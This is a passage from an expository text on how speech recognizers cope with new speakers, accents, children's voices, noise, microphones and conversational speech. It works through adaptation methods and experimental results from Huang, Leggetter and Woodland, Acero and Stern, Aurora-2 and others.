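The throat and mouth form the vocal tract, which behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end. Such a tube, of length L, resonates at c/4L, 3c/4L and 5c/4L, where c is the speed of sound. These resonances are the formants, and they largely determine which vowel a listener hears. With c at 350 metres per second, a 17.5-centimetre tube has formants at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A 14-centimetre tube has them at 625, 1,875 and 3,125 Hz, so a shorter vocal tract raises all of them by the same proportion. Speakers also differ in pitch, which depends on the vocal cords, and in speaking rate and pronunciation.

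Each HMM state had one or more Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions over the features, and training on many speakers made these broader. Suppose one feature of a vowel has a variance of 1 within each person's speech, and speakers' averages for it have a variance of 3. A single Gaussian fitted to everyone has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2 instead of 1. If a second vowel lies 4 units higher in everyone's speech, the two vowels are four standard deviations apart for any one speaker but only two in the pooled model, so the recognizer confuses them more often.

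The broad distribution can still fail for some speakers. If a speaker's average is 4 units above the norm, their first vowel falls exactly at the model's average for the second. If speakers' averages follow a bell curve, about one speaker in a hundred is at least that far above the norm. Several Gaussians per state help with common groupings, such as men's and women's voices, but not with a voice unlike any in the training recordings.

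### One voice or many

In *On Speaker-Independent, Speaker-Dependent, and Speaker-Adaptive Speech Recognition*, Huang and Lee (1991) measured how much speaker-specific data improves recognition. They used SPHINX, a leading speaker-independent recognizer from Carnegie Mellon University, on the Resource Management task. The test set had 120 sentences from each of two men and two women. Huang's *A Study on Speaker-Adaptive Speech Recognition* gives the word error rate (WER) for each speaker. The third column shows the effect of adapting the speaker-independent system with 40 sentences from the speaker.

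| Speaker | Speaker-independent | Adapted, 40 sentences | Speaker-dependent, 600 sentences | Speaker-dependent, 2,400 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BJW (woman) | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| JRM (woman) | 5.8% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| JLS (man) | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| LPN (man) | 3.6% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Average | 4.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

When trained on 2,400 sentences from the speaker, the system made about a third as many errors as the speaker-independent system. Huang cautioned that the comparison is not fair because the speaker-independent system was trained on 3,990 sentences from about 100 people. But that was more speech in total, so a shortage of data cannot explain its higher error rate. A better reason for caution is that the speaker-dependent training started from the speaker-independent models, so the speaker-dependent systems also benefited indirectly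 from the other voices.

Speakers varied widely around these averages. Forty sentences removed 40% of the errors for JRM but only 4% for JLS, who also gained little from 600 sentences.

A model trained on one speaker can work very poorly for another. Huang tested the models trained on 2,400 sentences by LPN on the other three speakers. The WER was 0.4% for LPN and 8.5% for JLS, the other man, but 55.3% and 62.1% for the two women. Huang then trained a small neural network to convert each speaker's features into LPN's, using 40 sentences that both had recorded. This reduced the average WER for the three speakers from 41.9% to 6.8%. The speaker-independent system still did better, but the experiment shows that much of the mismatch between two voices is regular enough for a program to learn from a few minutes of speech.

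### Averaging old and new evidence

Most users will not record 600 sentences before using a recognizer, so adaptation starts from a speaker-independent model and adjusts it with a small amount of the user's speech. A few minutes of speech contain very few examples of each sound. Ordinary training on them would therefore lose the model's reliable estimate of the average speaker and produce only an unreliable estimate of the user.

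Gauvain and Lee, in *MAP Estimation of Continuous Density HMM* (1992), combined the two estimates. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that make the recordings x most probable. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation picks the θ that maximizes f(x|θ) × g(θ), where g is a prior distribution that says which values were plausible before the new speaker said anything. For a single feature, take a Gaussian with a fixed variance and an old mean μ. The best new mean m minimizes

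Σₜ cₜ(xₜ − m)² + τ(m − μ)²

Here xₜ is the feature at frame t (each frame is 10 milliseconds), and cₜ is the probability that the frame belongs to this Gaussian. The first term penalizes distance from the new speech, and the second penalizes distance from the old mean. The weight τ sets how strongly the old mean resists change. Setting the derivative to zero gives τ(m − μ) = Σₜ cₜ(xₜ − m), and therefore

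m = (τμ + Σₜ cₜxₜ) / (τ + Σₜ cₜ)

The new mean is a weighted average in which the old mean counts as much as τ frames of speech. Suppose τ is 10, the old mean is 0 and the speaker's frames average 2. Five frames that certainly belong to this Gaussian move the mean to (10 × 0 + 5 × 2)/15 = 0.67, and ninety frames move it to 180/100 = 1.8. With enough speech, the old mean has almost no effect and the result is nearly the same as ordinary training. Gauvain and Lee estimated the priors from differences between groups of the original training recordings, such as recordings of different speakers.

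They tested the method on seven men and five women, again on the Resource Management task but with simpler acoustic models than Huang's and recordings reduced to telephone bandwidth. The table gives the word error rate after different amounts of speech from each person.

| | None | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the speaker alone | – | 31.5% | 12.1% | 3.5% |
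| Speaker-independent model, adapted | 13.9% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Separate models for men and women, adapted | 11.5% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

A recognizer trained on only two minutes of the target speaker's speech did much worse than one trained on a large collection of other speakers, but adding those two minutes to the collection removed 37% of the errors. Errors fell by 51% for women and 22% for men, possibly because the original models fitted women less well, which would be consistent with the benefit of separate models for men and women. With half an hour of the target speaker's speech, the starting point made no real difference.

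MAP adaptation is seriously limited because it changes only the Gaussians for sounds that occur in the new speech. If the speaker has not yet said a word with the vowel of "boy", the recognizer still uses a model of how the average person pronounces that vowel.

### Moving many means at once

Leggetter and Woodland (1995), in *Maximum likelihood linear regression for speaker adaptation*, avoided this limitation by assuming that similar sounds change in similar ways from one speaker to another. Their method, usually called MLLR, estimates one linear transformation and applies it to many means. For a single feature, the method changes the old mean μ to aμ + b. Suppose the old means of three sounds are 1, 3 and 5, and a new speaker has produced the first two with averages of 1.6 and 4.0. The line through those two points has a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, so the method moves the third mean from 5 to 6.4,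 although the speaker has never made that sound.

Leggetter and Woodland's recognizer used 39 features, so each mean was a list of 39 numbers. They put a 1 in front of the list to get an extended mean ξ, and computed the new mean as Wξ, where W is a matrix of 39 × 40 = 1,560 numbers. The recognizer had 1,778 states with six Gaussians each, so its means contained about 416,000 numbers. Estimating W therefore takes far less speech than estimating every mean separately.

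The best W makes the new speaker's recordings as probable as possible. For Gaussians that share a transformation, this means minimizing

Σₜ Σᵣ γᵣ(t) (oₜ − Wξᵣ)ᵀ Cᵣ⁻¹ (oₜ − Wξᵣ)

where oₜ is the feature vector at frame t, γᵣ(t) is the probability that Gaussian r produced it, and Cᵣ holds that Gaussian's variances. The expression adds up the squared distances between the speech and the moved means, with less weight on features that vary a lot. Setting its derivative to zero gives 40 linear equations in 40 unknowns for each row of W, which a computer solves directly. If all the variances were equal, this would be ordinary least-squares regression. The variances matter in practice, however, because least squares gave a WER of 3.5% in a test where MLLR gave 2.7%.

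Leggetter and Woodland also worked on Resource Management, with 12 speakers. Their speaker-independent system had a WER of 4.3%, and retraining it on 600 sentences from each speaker reduced this to 1.8%. The first figure matches Huang's, but the systems and test speakers were different. Applying a single transformation to all the Gaussians began to help after three sentences, about 11 seconds of speech. With 40 sentences, the system could divide the Gaussians into 15 groups of similar sounds, each with its own transformation. This lowered WER by 37%, to 2.7%, which was nearly two thirds of the improvement from retraining.

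With too many groups for the amount of speech, each has too little for a reliable estimate, and accuracy falls quickly. Leggetter and Woodland also tried simpler transformations that stretch and shift each feature separately. Each transformation needs only 78 numbers, so 300 of them use as many numbers as 15 full matrices. With 300, WER was 3.2%. The features evidently do not change independently when the speaker changes.

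### Rescaling the frequency axis

The third method, vocal tract length normalization, adjusts the incoming features for the speaker's anatomy without changing the models. A shorter vocal tract raises the formants by a roughly constant factor, so a program can multiply the frequencies by a number that cancels the difference. For the 14-centimetre tube that number is 0.8, which turns 625, 1,875 and 3,125 Hz back into 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz.

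In *Recognition of Conversational Telephone Speech Using the Janus Speech Engine*, Zeppenfeld, Finke and colleagues applied a nonlinear version of this scaling to Switchboard telephone calls. Their program estimated the speaker's second formant and compared it with the average over all speakers to get a first guess at the scaling. It then tried several values near that guess and kept the one that made the speech most probable under a phone recognizer. Normalization reduced WER from 46.0% to 43.9%. In another test, WER was almost two points lower with this search than with the formant estimate alone.

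The method estimates only one number per speaker, so it should need less speech than MLLR. But it corrects less, because a single number cannot represent how someone pronounces a particular vowel. Zeppenfeld and colleagues therefore applied MLLR as well.

### Adapting to the recognizer's own transcript

MAP and MLLR both require a record of which sounds the speaker made. If the user reads prepared sentences, the system has a correct transcript and the adaptation is supervised. In ordinary use, the system adapts to the speaker using its own transcript, much as a self-trained parser learns from its own trees, and then transcribes the speech again.

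Errors in the recognizer's transcript can assign speech to the wrong models during adaptation. If the speaker says "fourteen" and the recognizer writes "forty", some frames of the final "n" are assigned to models of other sounds. On Resource Management, such errors did little harm. With 40 sentences, Leggetter and Woodland found that MLLR removed 32% of the errors using the recognizer's transcript, against 37% using the correct one. With 600 sentences, the two WERs differed by only 0.1 points. They explain that the first transcript was mostly right and that each transformation covered so many sounds that a few misplaced frames barely affected it.

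Switchboard was a harder test, because more than 40% of the words in the first transcript were wrong. One round of adaptation lowered WER by 1.4 points, and a second lowered it by only another 0.2. Zeppenfeld and colleagues found that the gain was much larger when they supplied the correct transcript. It was also substantial when they kept the recognizer's transcript but removed the wrong words, which suggests that the errors were limiting the gain from adaptation.

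The errors in a recognizer's output aren't marked when it is in use, so Zeppenfeld and colleagues looked for unstable words. They ran the recognizer several times with different language model weights, and treated a word as probably right if it appeared in every version and suspect if it didn't. This test judged words correctly only about 70% of the time, but ignoring the suspect words still improved WER by 1.4 points over adaptation on the whole transcript. Adaptation with this filter reduced WER from 43.4% to 40.8%, removing 6% of the errors, compared with 32% on Resource Management. The poorer transcripts are probably one reason for the smaller gain, though conversational speech is also harder to recognize in other ways.

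Unsupervised adaptation tends to help least where the recognizer performs worst. The recognizer's first transcript of an unusual voice is poor, so the system has less reliable evidence about how that voice differs.

### Accents and the pronunciation dictionary

An accent can cause two kinds of mismatch. The speaker may use the phones listed in the dictionary but pronounce them differently, for instance with the tongue further forward in a vowel. MAP or MLLR can reduce this acoustic mismatch by moving the means. The speaker may also use different phones from those listed. Many people in England, unlike most Americans, don't pronounce the "r" in "car". If the dictionary lists only the American form, the recognizer has to match an "r" to speech that contains none.

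Moving the means is a poor way to correct for a wrong dictionary entry. If a speaker drops the "r" in "car" but the dictionary includes it, the recognizer must still assign at least 30 milliseconds of the vowel to "r", because each of a phone's three states takes up at least one frame. Adapting to this speech then pulls the model of "r" toward a vowel, which could make "red", where the same speaker does pronounce the "r", harder to recognize. The right fix is to add a second pronunciation to the dictionary.

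Extra pronunciations can also introduce errors. Once "sore" can lack its "r", it sounds the same as "saw", and only the language model can separate them. Zeppenfeld and colleagues warn that adding variants often makes a recognizer less accurate for this reason. They wrote rules that generated an average of 1.8 variants per dictionary entry, then estimated how likely each variant was from the speaker's rate, pitch and word durations. A variant typical of fast speech therefore received little weight when someone was speaking slowly. In preliminary tests, this reduced WER from 39.0% to 37.6%.

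That result supports treating pronunciation separately from acoustics, since the system already adapted its acoustic models to each speaker. It provides little evidence about accents, because the rules mostly described reductions common in casual American speech, such as merging a weak vowel with a following "n" or "l". Zeppenfeld and colleagues also name accent as only one of several causes of variation, along with speaking style and rate.

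A researcher could train one recognizer on each accent, using comparable speech, and test both recognizers on both accents. Swapping only their dictionaries would then show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the listed pronunciations, and swapping only their acoustic models would show how much comes from the sounds.

### Children and older people

Children's speech differs from adults' in several ways. Lee, Potamianos and Narayanan (1999), in *Acoustics of children's speech*, measured recordings of 436 children aged 5 to 17 and 56 adults. Younger children had longer speech sounds, higher formants and less consistency from one utterance to the next. The length of speech sounds and its variability fell quickly between the ages of 9 and 12, reaching adult levels at about 12. In their earlier *Analysis of children's speech* (1997), the same researchers reported that children's speech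 became fully adult in all measured respects at about 15.

In *Robust recognition of children's speech*, Potamianos and Narayanan (2003) tested acoustic models trained on adults with children of various ages. On average, the word error rate was two to five times as high for children as for adults, and it rose as the children got younger. Combining rescaling of the frequency axis with transformation of the models reduced the error rate by 25% to 45%, depending on the training and test conditions. Models for specific ages lowered it by a further 10%. If the error rate started at five times the adult rate, even a 45% reduction would leave it at 2.75 times the adult rate.

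Unfamiliarity is not the only reason recognizers do poorly on children's voices. Wilpon and Jacobsen (1996) tested a recognizer for strings of spoken digits on a large database of telephone speech. They found that representative training data was sufficient only for speakers between 15 and about 70. Outside that range, error rates rose dramatically, even when each age group had a balanced share of the training recordings.

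The lower age limit was sharp for boys, which Wilpon and Jacobsen attributed to the change in pitch at puberty, and gradual for girls, which they attributed to slow growth of the vocal tract. Errors also rose gradually among older people, perhaps because of changes around the vocal cords and in the control of the speech muscles. The finding about training data means that a large part of the extra error at both ends of the age range occurred because the speech was harder for these recognizers, rather than because it was missing from the training set.

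The telephone may have made children's speech harder to recognize. By the tube formula, a child with a vocal tract of 10.5 centimetres has a third formant at about 4,170 Hz, but an ordinary telephone line of the time carried little above 3,400 Hz. Neither frequency scaling nor more training speech can restore a formant that the line has removed. Li and Russell (2001), in *Why is automatic recognition of children's speech difficult?*, found that children's average third formant was above 4,000 Hz in many cases. Recognition accuracy for children fell rapidly once the upper frequency limit was lowered to 6,000 Hz or less, while other signal-processing choices, such as the length of the analysis window, made little difference. D'Arcy and Russell (2005), in *A comparison of human and computer recognition accuracy for children's speech*, note that reduced bandwidth harms recognition of children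 more than recognition of adults.

Variability is probably the other reason why training on children was not enough. Frequency scaling corrects a difference that stays the same throughout a child's speech. If the child says the same word differently each time, no single scaling factor fits every version. Distributions trained on many such children are also broad, for the same reason as distributions trained on many adults.

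Elenius and Blomberg (2005), in *Adaptation and normalization experiments in speech recognition*, worked with children aged four to eight who read or repeated strings of digits. Adaptation and vocal tract length normalization greatly improved a recognizer trained on adults, but it still did worse than one trained on children. Background noise and stretches without speech also easily disrupted the choice of scaling factor. Separate models for each age helped only a little, in contrast to the 10% reduction that Potamianos and Narayanan reported.

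Elenius and Blomberg also trained one recognizer on adults and children together. It did as well on each group as the recognizer trained on that group alone, though the vocabularies were small. Sekine, by contrast, had found that training a grammar on a mixture of text types was not the best choice for any of them.

Neural networks have since replaced the Gaussian models used in these experiments, but children remain harder to recognize than adults. *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap*, an undated guide from The Learning Agency, reports that the best current models have a WER as low as 5% for adults in real-world settings and between 11% and 18% for children. The children's rates are roughly two to four times the adult rate, which is largely within the range that Potamianos and Narayanan found with Gaussian models. This ratio may exaggerate the typical gap because the guide compares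 children with the best adult result.

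## Speech recognizers facing noise and unfamiliar microphones

A recognizer that has adapted to a user's voice can still fail when that user changes microphones or turns on a fan, although other people usually have little trouble understanding the speech. These changes affect the signal in a fairly simple way, unlike a new voice, and most remedies start from an equation for that effect.

### How a microphone and noise change the features

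Acero and Stern (1990), in *Towards Environment-Independent Spoken Language Systems*, describe the path from the speaker to the recognizer as a filter followed by added noise. The filter represents the microphone and anything else that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. At any one frequency, the power that reaches the recognizer is

Y = HX + N

where X is the power of the clean speech, H is the effect of the filter and N is the power of the noise. The powers add in this way, at least on average, if the noise is independent of the speech.

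Recognizers use the logarithm of the power. If lower-case letters stand for natural logarithms, then y = x + h when there is no noise. The microphone therefore adds a constant to the log spectrum. The constant may differ between frequencies, but it stays the same throughout a recording. With noise and a neutral microphone (h = 0), the result is

y = ln(exp(x) + exp(n)) = x + ln(1 + exp(n − x))

Suppose a vowel has a log power of 10 at some frequency and a weak consonant has 6, where one unit is about 4.3 decibels. A microphone with h = 3 raises these to 13 and 9, so the contrast is still 4. Noise at 8 instead raises the vowel to 10 + ln(1 + exp(−2)) = 10.13 and the consonant to 6 + ln(1 + exp(2)) = 8.13. The contrast shrinks to 2, and adding a constant to both levels cannot restore it. The noise also raises a pause from 0 to 8.00, so the consonant is only 0.13 above the pause, down from 6.

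The features were usually cepstral coefficients, which are weighted sums of the log powers at different frequencies. A microphone that adds a constant to the log power at each frequency therefore also adds a constant to each coefficient.

Noise shrinks the range of the features reliably enough that the range can be used to detect noise. In *Adaptation and Compensation*, Gouvêa, Moreno and colleagues sorted recordings into clean and noisy using only the difference between the highest and lowest values of a coefficient that tracks overall loudness.

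### The same speech through two microphones

Acero and Stern tested SPHINX, the recognizer from Huang's experiments on speakers, on utterances recorded simultaneously with two microphones. One was a close-talking microphone, and the other stood on a desk and also picked up background noise, echoes, other people's voices and keyboard clicks. The vocabulary consisted of 104 easily confused words, and SPHINX used no grammar. The table gives word accuracy.

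| Trained on | Tested on close-talking microphone | Tested on desk microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Close-talking microphone | 85.3% | 18.6% |
| Desk microphone | 36.9% | 76.5% |
| Both | 78.3% | 69.7% |

Changing the test microphone lowered the first system's accuracy by 66.7 points. Training on the desk microphone recovered 57.9 of them, so only 8.8 points reflect speech that was harder to recognize. Because the speakers and words were identical, this comparison separates the effect of mismatch between training and test conditions from the difficulty of the speech unusually clearly. The second system is further evidence of the effect of mismatch, because it did much worse on the clean recordings than on the noisy ones, even though the clean ones were easier for a recognizer with suitable training.

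Even with matching training, the desk microphone caused 60% more errors than the close-talking one. Most of the additional errors were confusions between weak speech sounds and silence or noise, and other people's voices caused many of the rest.

The loss in accuracy varied greatly. Che, Rahim and Flanagan (1992) reported that SPHINX, trained on a close-talking microphone five inches from the speaker, fell from 96% to 71% accuracy when tested with an array of microphones ten feet away. With the model of desk microphone that Acero and Stern originally used, accuracy was 18.6% in their recordings and 41.8% in a separate set, again after training on a close-talking microphone. The microphone model alone is therefore a poor description of a domain, since the room, the noise and the speakers also affect accuracy.

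### Removing the microphone's constant

If a microphone adds a constant to every feature, cepstral mean subtraction can remove it even when its value is unknown. A program averages each feature over the utterance and subtracts the average from every frame. The constant shifts the average by the same amount as it shifts each frame, so the subtraction cancels it.

*Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, a handbook chapter, explains when subtracting the average works. The filtering by the microphone or telephone line must stay the same during the utterance, and its effects must die away within the recognizer's 25-millisecond analysis window. The method copes with different telephone lines and microphones, but fails in rooms where echoes last nearly as long as the window or longer. It also assumes that the average contains no information about the words. That is reasonable for a long sentence, but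 if someone says only one drawn-out vowel, the subtraction removes much of the vowel.

Mean subtraction removes only part of the effect of noise. In the earlier example, the clean vowel and consonant are 2 units above and below their average. Noise reduces both distances to 1 unit. Subtracting the mean corrects the shift in the average but leaves the difference between the two sounds at half its original size.

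RASTA filtering (short for "relative spectral") removes the constant without waiting for the end of the utterance. It tracks the log power in each frequency band and filters out changes much slower or faster than those of normal speech. A constant doesn't change, so the filter removes it. The method can also follow a channel that drifts slowly, but this relies on the assumption that slow changes come from the channel and not from the speech. It has the same weakness with loud noise as mean subtraction.

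### Removing the noise

Spectral subtraction measures the average noise power during pauses and subtracts it from the power of each frame before taking the logarithm. The method assumes that the noise stays about the same when the person starts speaking.

Small errors in that assumption can have large effects. In the example, the consonant's power is exp(6) = 403 and the noise's is exp(8) = 2,981, a total of 3,384. Subtracting 2,981 recovers the consonant's 403. If the noise is 10% weaker in that frame, the total is 3,086 and the subtraction leaves only 105, whose logarithm is 4.66 instead of 6. If the noise is 20% weaker, the result is negative and has no logarithm, so the program must substitute a minimum value.

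The usual versions also treat each frequency separately, which Acero and Stern found produced many frames that did not resemble speech. Subtracting the noise and then correcting for the microphone worked no better than subtracting the noise alone, because the two steps interfered with each other.

They therefore developed two methods that correct for noise and the microphone at the same time. The first, SNR-dependent cepstral normalization (SDCN), adds a correction to the features that depends on how much louder the current frame is than the noise. In loud frames it mostly corrects for the microphone, and in quiet ones it mostly suppresses noise. The program learns the corrections by comparing simultaneous recordings from the old and new microphones, so every new microphone requires new paired recordings.

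The second method, codeword-dependent cepstral normalization (CDCN), needs no paired recordings. It starts with a codebook, a collection of typical feature vectors from clean speech. For each new utterance, it searches for the noise and filter that would bring the corrected frames closest to entries in the codebook. *Multivariate-Gaussian-Based Cepstral Normalization* points out that CDCN requires stronger assumptions, namely that the environment filters the speech and adds noise, whereas methods based on paired recordings assume little about how the environment changes the speech.

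The table compares word accuracy for the main methods.

| Method | Trained close-talking, tested desk | Trained desk, tested close-talking | Trained and tested desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.6% | 36.9% | 76.5% |
| Correction for the microphone only | 38.3% | 50.9% | 76.5% |
| Simple spectral subtraction | 37.2% | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Spectral subtraction adjusted to the noise level | 64.8% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
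| SDCN | 67.2% | 76.4% | 75.5% |
| CDCN | 74.9% | 73.7% | 77.9% |

With CDCN, a recognizer trained only on the close-talking microphone came within 1.6 points of one trained on the desk microphone. Few methods of adapting parsers or taggers without labelled target text recovered as much of the loss. This is probably because Acero and Stern had a good model of what had changed, while nobody could describe the difference between newspaper articles and e-mails in a short equation.

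Acero and Stern then tested CDCN on recordings that they had collected after finishing the method. They again trained SPHINX on the close-talking microphone.

| Test microphone | No correction | CDCN |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| On a stand | 71.4% | 80.7% |
| Different desk microphone | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Original desk microphone, new recordings | 41.8% | 73.9% |
| Clip-on, with a radio link | 55.9% | 81.7% |

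CDCN helped most where the loss of accuracy was greatest. On the close-talking microphone, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 5 points in these tests. Acero and Stern thought short utterances provided too little speech to estimate the noise and filter well. In *Towards Microphone-Independent Speech Recognition* (1990), they set the goal of a system that works acceptably with any microphone in an uncontrolled environment, without data about it in advance, and acknowledged that no system yet did so.

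A recognizer can also ignore damaged frequencies instead of repairing them. People easily understand speech that contains only frequencies below 3,000 Hz, or only those above 1,000 Hz, but recognizers trained on the full range fail badly on both. Lippmann and Carlson (1997), in *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability*, estimated how far the speech stood above the noise in each frequency band and used missing feature theory to adjust the recognizer's probability calculations accordingly. Accuracy on spoken digits rose from below 50% to above 95% across many conditions. The method depends on knowing which bands are unreliable, and Lippmann and Carlson left to future work the problem of estimating this as the sound changes.

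### Changing the acoustic models

A program can also leave the noisy speech as it is and change the models to match it. The most direct way is to take some noise from the current utterance, mix it into all the clean training recordings and train new models. This should give excellent results, according to the handbook chapter, but retraining for every utterance is practical only for very small systems.

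Parallel model combination and vector Taylor series adaptation approximate the result without retraining. Both take a recognizer trained on clean speech and a separate noise model, and calculate how the noise would change each of the recognizer's Gaussians. As a simplified example with one frequency and one Gaussian, suppose the clean speech has a mean of 6 and a variance of 4, and the noise has a mean of 8 and a variance of 1. The noise equation then gives a new mean of about 8.13.

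The Taylor series method finds the new variance by replacing the curve in the equation with a straight line that touches it at the two means. The slope of this line with respect to the speech is

g = 1 / (1 + exp(n − x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.12

So if the speech level rises by 1, the noisy feature rises by only 0.12. The slope with respect to the noise is 1 − g, or 0.88. The new variance is 0.12² × 4 + 0.88² × 1, which is about 0.83, and nearly all of it comes from the noise. The adapted Gaussian correctly reflects how little information this frequency contains about the consonant.

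The common log-normal version of parallel model combination converts the Gaussians for speech and noise from log power to power, adds their means and variances, and converts the result back. It assumes that the sum is log-normal like its parts, which is only approximately true. Both methods need a good estimate of the noise, and the recognizer has to recalculate thousands of Gaussians when the noise changes.

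MLLR was designed to adapt models to new speakers. It can also adapt them to noisy speech, but severe noise requires many transformations, and estimating these requires more speech.

Mixed-condition training, also called multistyle training, avoids these calculations by including many kinds of noise or microphones in the training recordings. It mainly assumes that developers can anticipate what the recognizer will encounter. In Acero and Stern's experiment, training on both microphones lowered accuracy on each by about 7 points compared with training on that microphone alone, because the Gaussians become broader, as they do with pooled speakers.

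### Comparisons with listeners

Lippmann compared recognizers with people on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Researchers had recorded the speech in a quiet place, then added noise from a car travelling at about 60 miles an hour. When the speech was 10 decibels stronger than the noise, a recognizer without adaptation made errors on more than 40% of the words. One that adapted its models to the noise got 12.8% wrong. Listeners got about 1% wrong with or without the noise.

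The recognizer needed only a few seconds of noise to adapt, but the test was favorable because the noise was steady and developers had samples of it in advance. A slamming door or a conversation at the next table would have been harder to model. In another test that Lippmann cites, the error rate of spoken-digit recognizers rose from about 2% in quiet to almost 100% when the noise was as strong as the speech. The best adaptation method still left an error rate of 40%, while two human listeners had error rates below 1%.

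Changing the microphone produced a similar gap. In a 1995 evaluation, speakers read business news in a slightly echoing office with some background noise. The best recognizer had a word error rate of 6.6% with a close-talking microphone and about 24% with a cheap desk microphone, despite extensive adaptation. Lippmann took the majority answer of three listeners as the human result, and its error rate was about 0.4% with the better microphones and 0.8% with the cheap one.

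The human figures come from *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition*, by Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues. Listeners could replay each sentence as often as they liked, the researchers corrected misspelled names afterwards, and using the majority answer removed most lapses of attention. Individual listeners averaged 1.5% errors with the close-talking microphone and 2.2% with the cheap one, or 2.0% and 3.3% before the spelling corrections. The comparison between microphones is imperfect because every speaker used the close-talking microphone but only some used the cheap one.

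These conditions make people look better than they would in ordinary conversation, but they cannot explain why the microphone affected the recognizer so much more than it affected people. Even without spelling corrections or majority answers, listeners' error rate rose by 1.3 points, while the recognizer's rose by about 17. This fits the definition of brittleness well, since the cheap microphone caused people few problems.

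### Aurora-2

Results like these were difficult to compare because laboratories used different speech and noise. A working group of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute therefore released Aurora-2, a collection of noisy recordings of spoken digit strings with fixed training and test sets. *Noise Robust Speech Recognition* describes how the group reduced clean recordings to telephone quality and added noise at levels from 20 decibels below the speech to 5 decibels above it.

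There were three test sets:

- Set A had noise from a subway, a crowd of voices, a car and an exhibition hall.
- Set B had noise from a restaurant, a street, an airport and a station.
- Set C had subway and street noise, and an additional filter that imitated a different channel.

Researchers could train on clean speech or on a mixed set with noises like those in set A. Set B therefore tests whether mixed training helps with noises that developers did not anticipate. ISLRN's catalogue entry, *AURORA Project Database 2.0*, lists the unfamiliar noises, the test with a different channel and the clean training set among the additions to the original version of the collection.

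A recognizer trained on clean speech got 0.38% of the digits wrong in clean recordings. In fairly mild noise, 20 decibels below the speech, its error rate was more than 14 times as high, at over 5%. Accuracy fell rapidly as the noise got louder.

Mixed training made the recognizer much more accurate in noise, including the unfamiliar noises of set B, but slightly less accurate on clean speech. A plausible explanation for the improvement on set B is that all additive noise raises quiet sounds more than loud ones. A recognizer trained on subway noise can learn this effect and use it to recognize speech in restaurant noise, even though the two noises have different spectra.

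Matching the features more closely still helped after mixed training. In the best case, cepstral mean subtraction removed 30% of the errors that remained with mixed training and 31% of those with clean training. Rescaling each feature to the same variance then removed nearly 9% of the remaining errors with either kind of training. Such simple adjustments alone produced some of the best results on Aurora-2.

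Other improvements depended more on the test noise resembling the training noise. In *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*, Droppo and Acero used Aurora-2 to examine discriminative training, which adjusts a system to separate right answers from wrong ones. They note that such methods tend to do very well when training and test data are similar but can significantly reduce accuracy when they are not. A developer who tested only on set A could therefore choose a method that makes the system worse in other conditions.

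Adding noise to a finished recording also fails to capture how people speak louder and differently in a noisy place. The handbook chapter nevertheless describes artificial noise as adequate for comparing methods, because those that did well on Aurora-2 generally also did well on recordings from real cars. Aurora-2's small vocabulary is a more serious limitation, since some methods that worked on digits failed, or needed too much computation, on a related test with 5,000 words.

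### Newer recognizers in noise

Neural recognizers have since surpassed these systems, and at least one has matched or beaten human listeners in noise. The AlphaGalileo press release *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes a 2024 study by Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff. They tested native British listeners and recognizers from Meta and OpenAI on English sentences whose words were hard to guess from context. The sentences had either steady noise with the spectrum of speech or pub noise, and some of the speakers wore cotton face masks.

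OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 did significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it did about as well. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 did worse. The old finding that people are far better than machines in noise therefore no longer holds for the best English recognizers. Chodroff says considerable challenges remain in almost all other languages.

Whisper large-v3 was trained on more than 500 years of speech, over a million times as much as the four hours in the Resource Management training set. That much speech probably includes many kinds of noise and microphone, so part of the model's success may come from mixed-condition training on a very large scale. The comparison with listeners doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of noise missing from its training data.

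The two recognizers also made different errors. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, which a reader would notice. Whisper usually produced full, grammatical sentences but tended to fill gaps with completely wrong information. Listeners were more likely to write down only the fragments they understood.

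## Read speech and conversation

The same speaker, using the same microphone in the same quiet room, can be much harder for a recognizer to transcribe when talking than when reading aloud. Most early speech research used read speech. *Spontaneous Speech Effects In Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition Applications* (Butzberger, Murveit and colleagues, 1992) explains that read speech cost much less to collect and let researchers control the words and sentence structures.

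### How conversation differs from reading aloud

Speakers in the Resource Management corpus read sentences averaging 3.3 seconds at a steady pace, and the corpus's builders discarded any recording with a hesitation or a slip. People who asked the ATIS system about flights had to work out what they wanted while they spoke. Their requests averaged 7.5 seconds and contained fillers ("uh" and "um"), false starts, word fragments and long pauses, and their speed changed within a sentence. Butzberger and colleagues' word error rates were typically around 5% on Resource Management and above 10% on ATIS, although the two tasks had comparable perplexities.

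A recognizer with no model of "um" has to match the sound to words in its vocabulary, so it may insert an "a" or an "and". False starts produce word sequences that rarely appear in the training data of a language model trained on edited text. Lippmann quotes an example from the Switchboard telephone calls: "I uh, I try to get maybe just one or two".

Speakers also reduce words. Ostendorf, Byrne and colleagues (1996), in *Modeling Systematic Variations in Pronunciation via a Language-Dependent Hidden Speaking Mode*, give the example of "because", whose first syllable can have a full vowel, have a weak vowel, or disappear. "Going to" can become "gonna" before a verb, as in "going to leave", but not before a noun phrase, as in "going to Boston". Words like "and" or "of" sometimes shrink to a few milliseconds of sound. A typical HMM recognizer cannot match such short words properly, because it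 needs at least 30 milliseconds for each phone. People tend to mumble what the listener already knows and to speak clearly when they change the subject.

### The first results on telephone conversations

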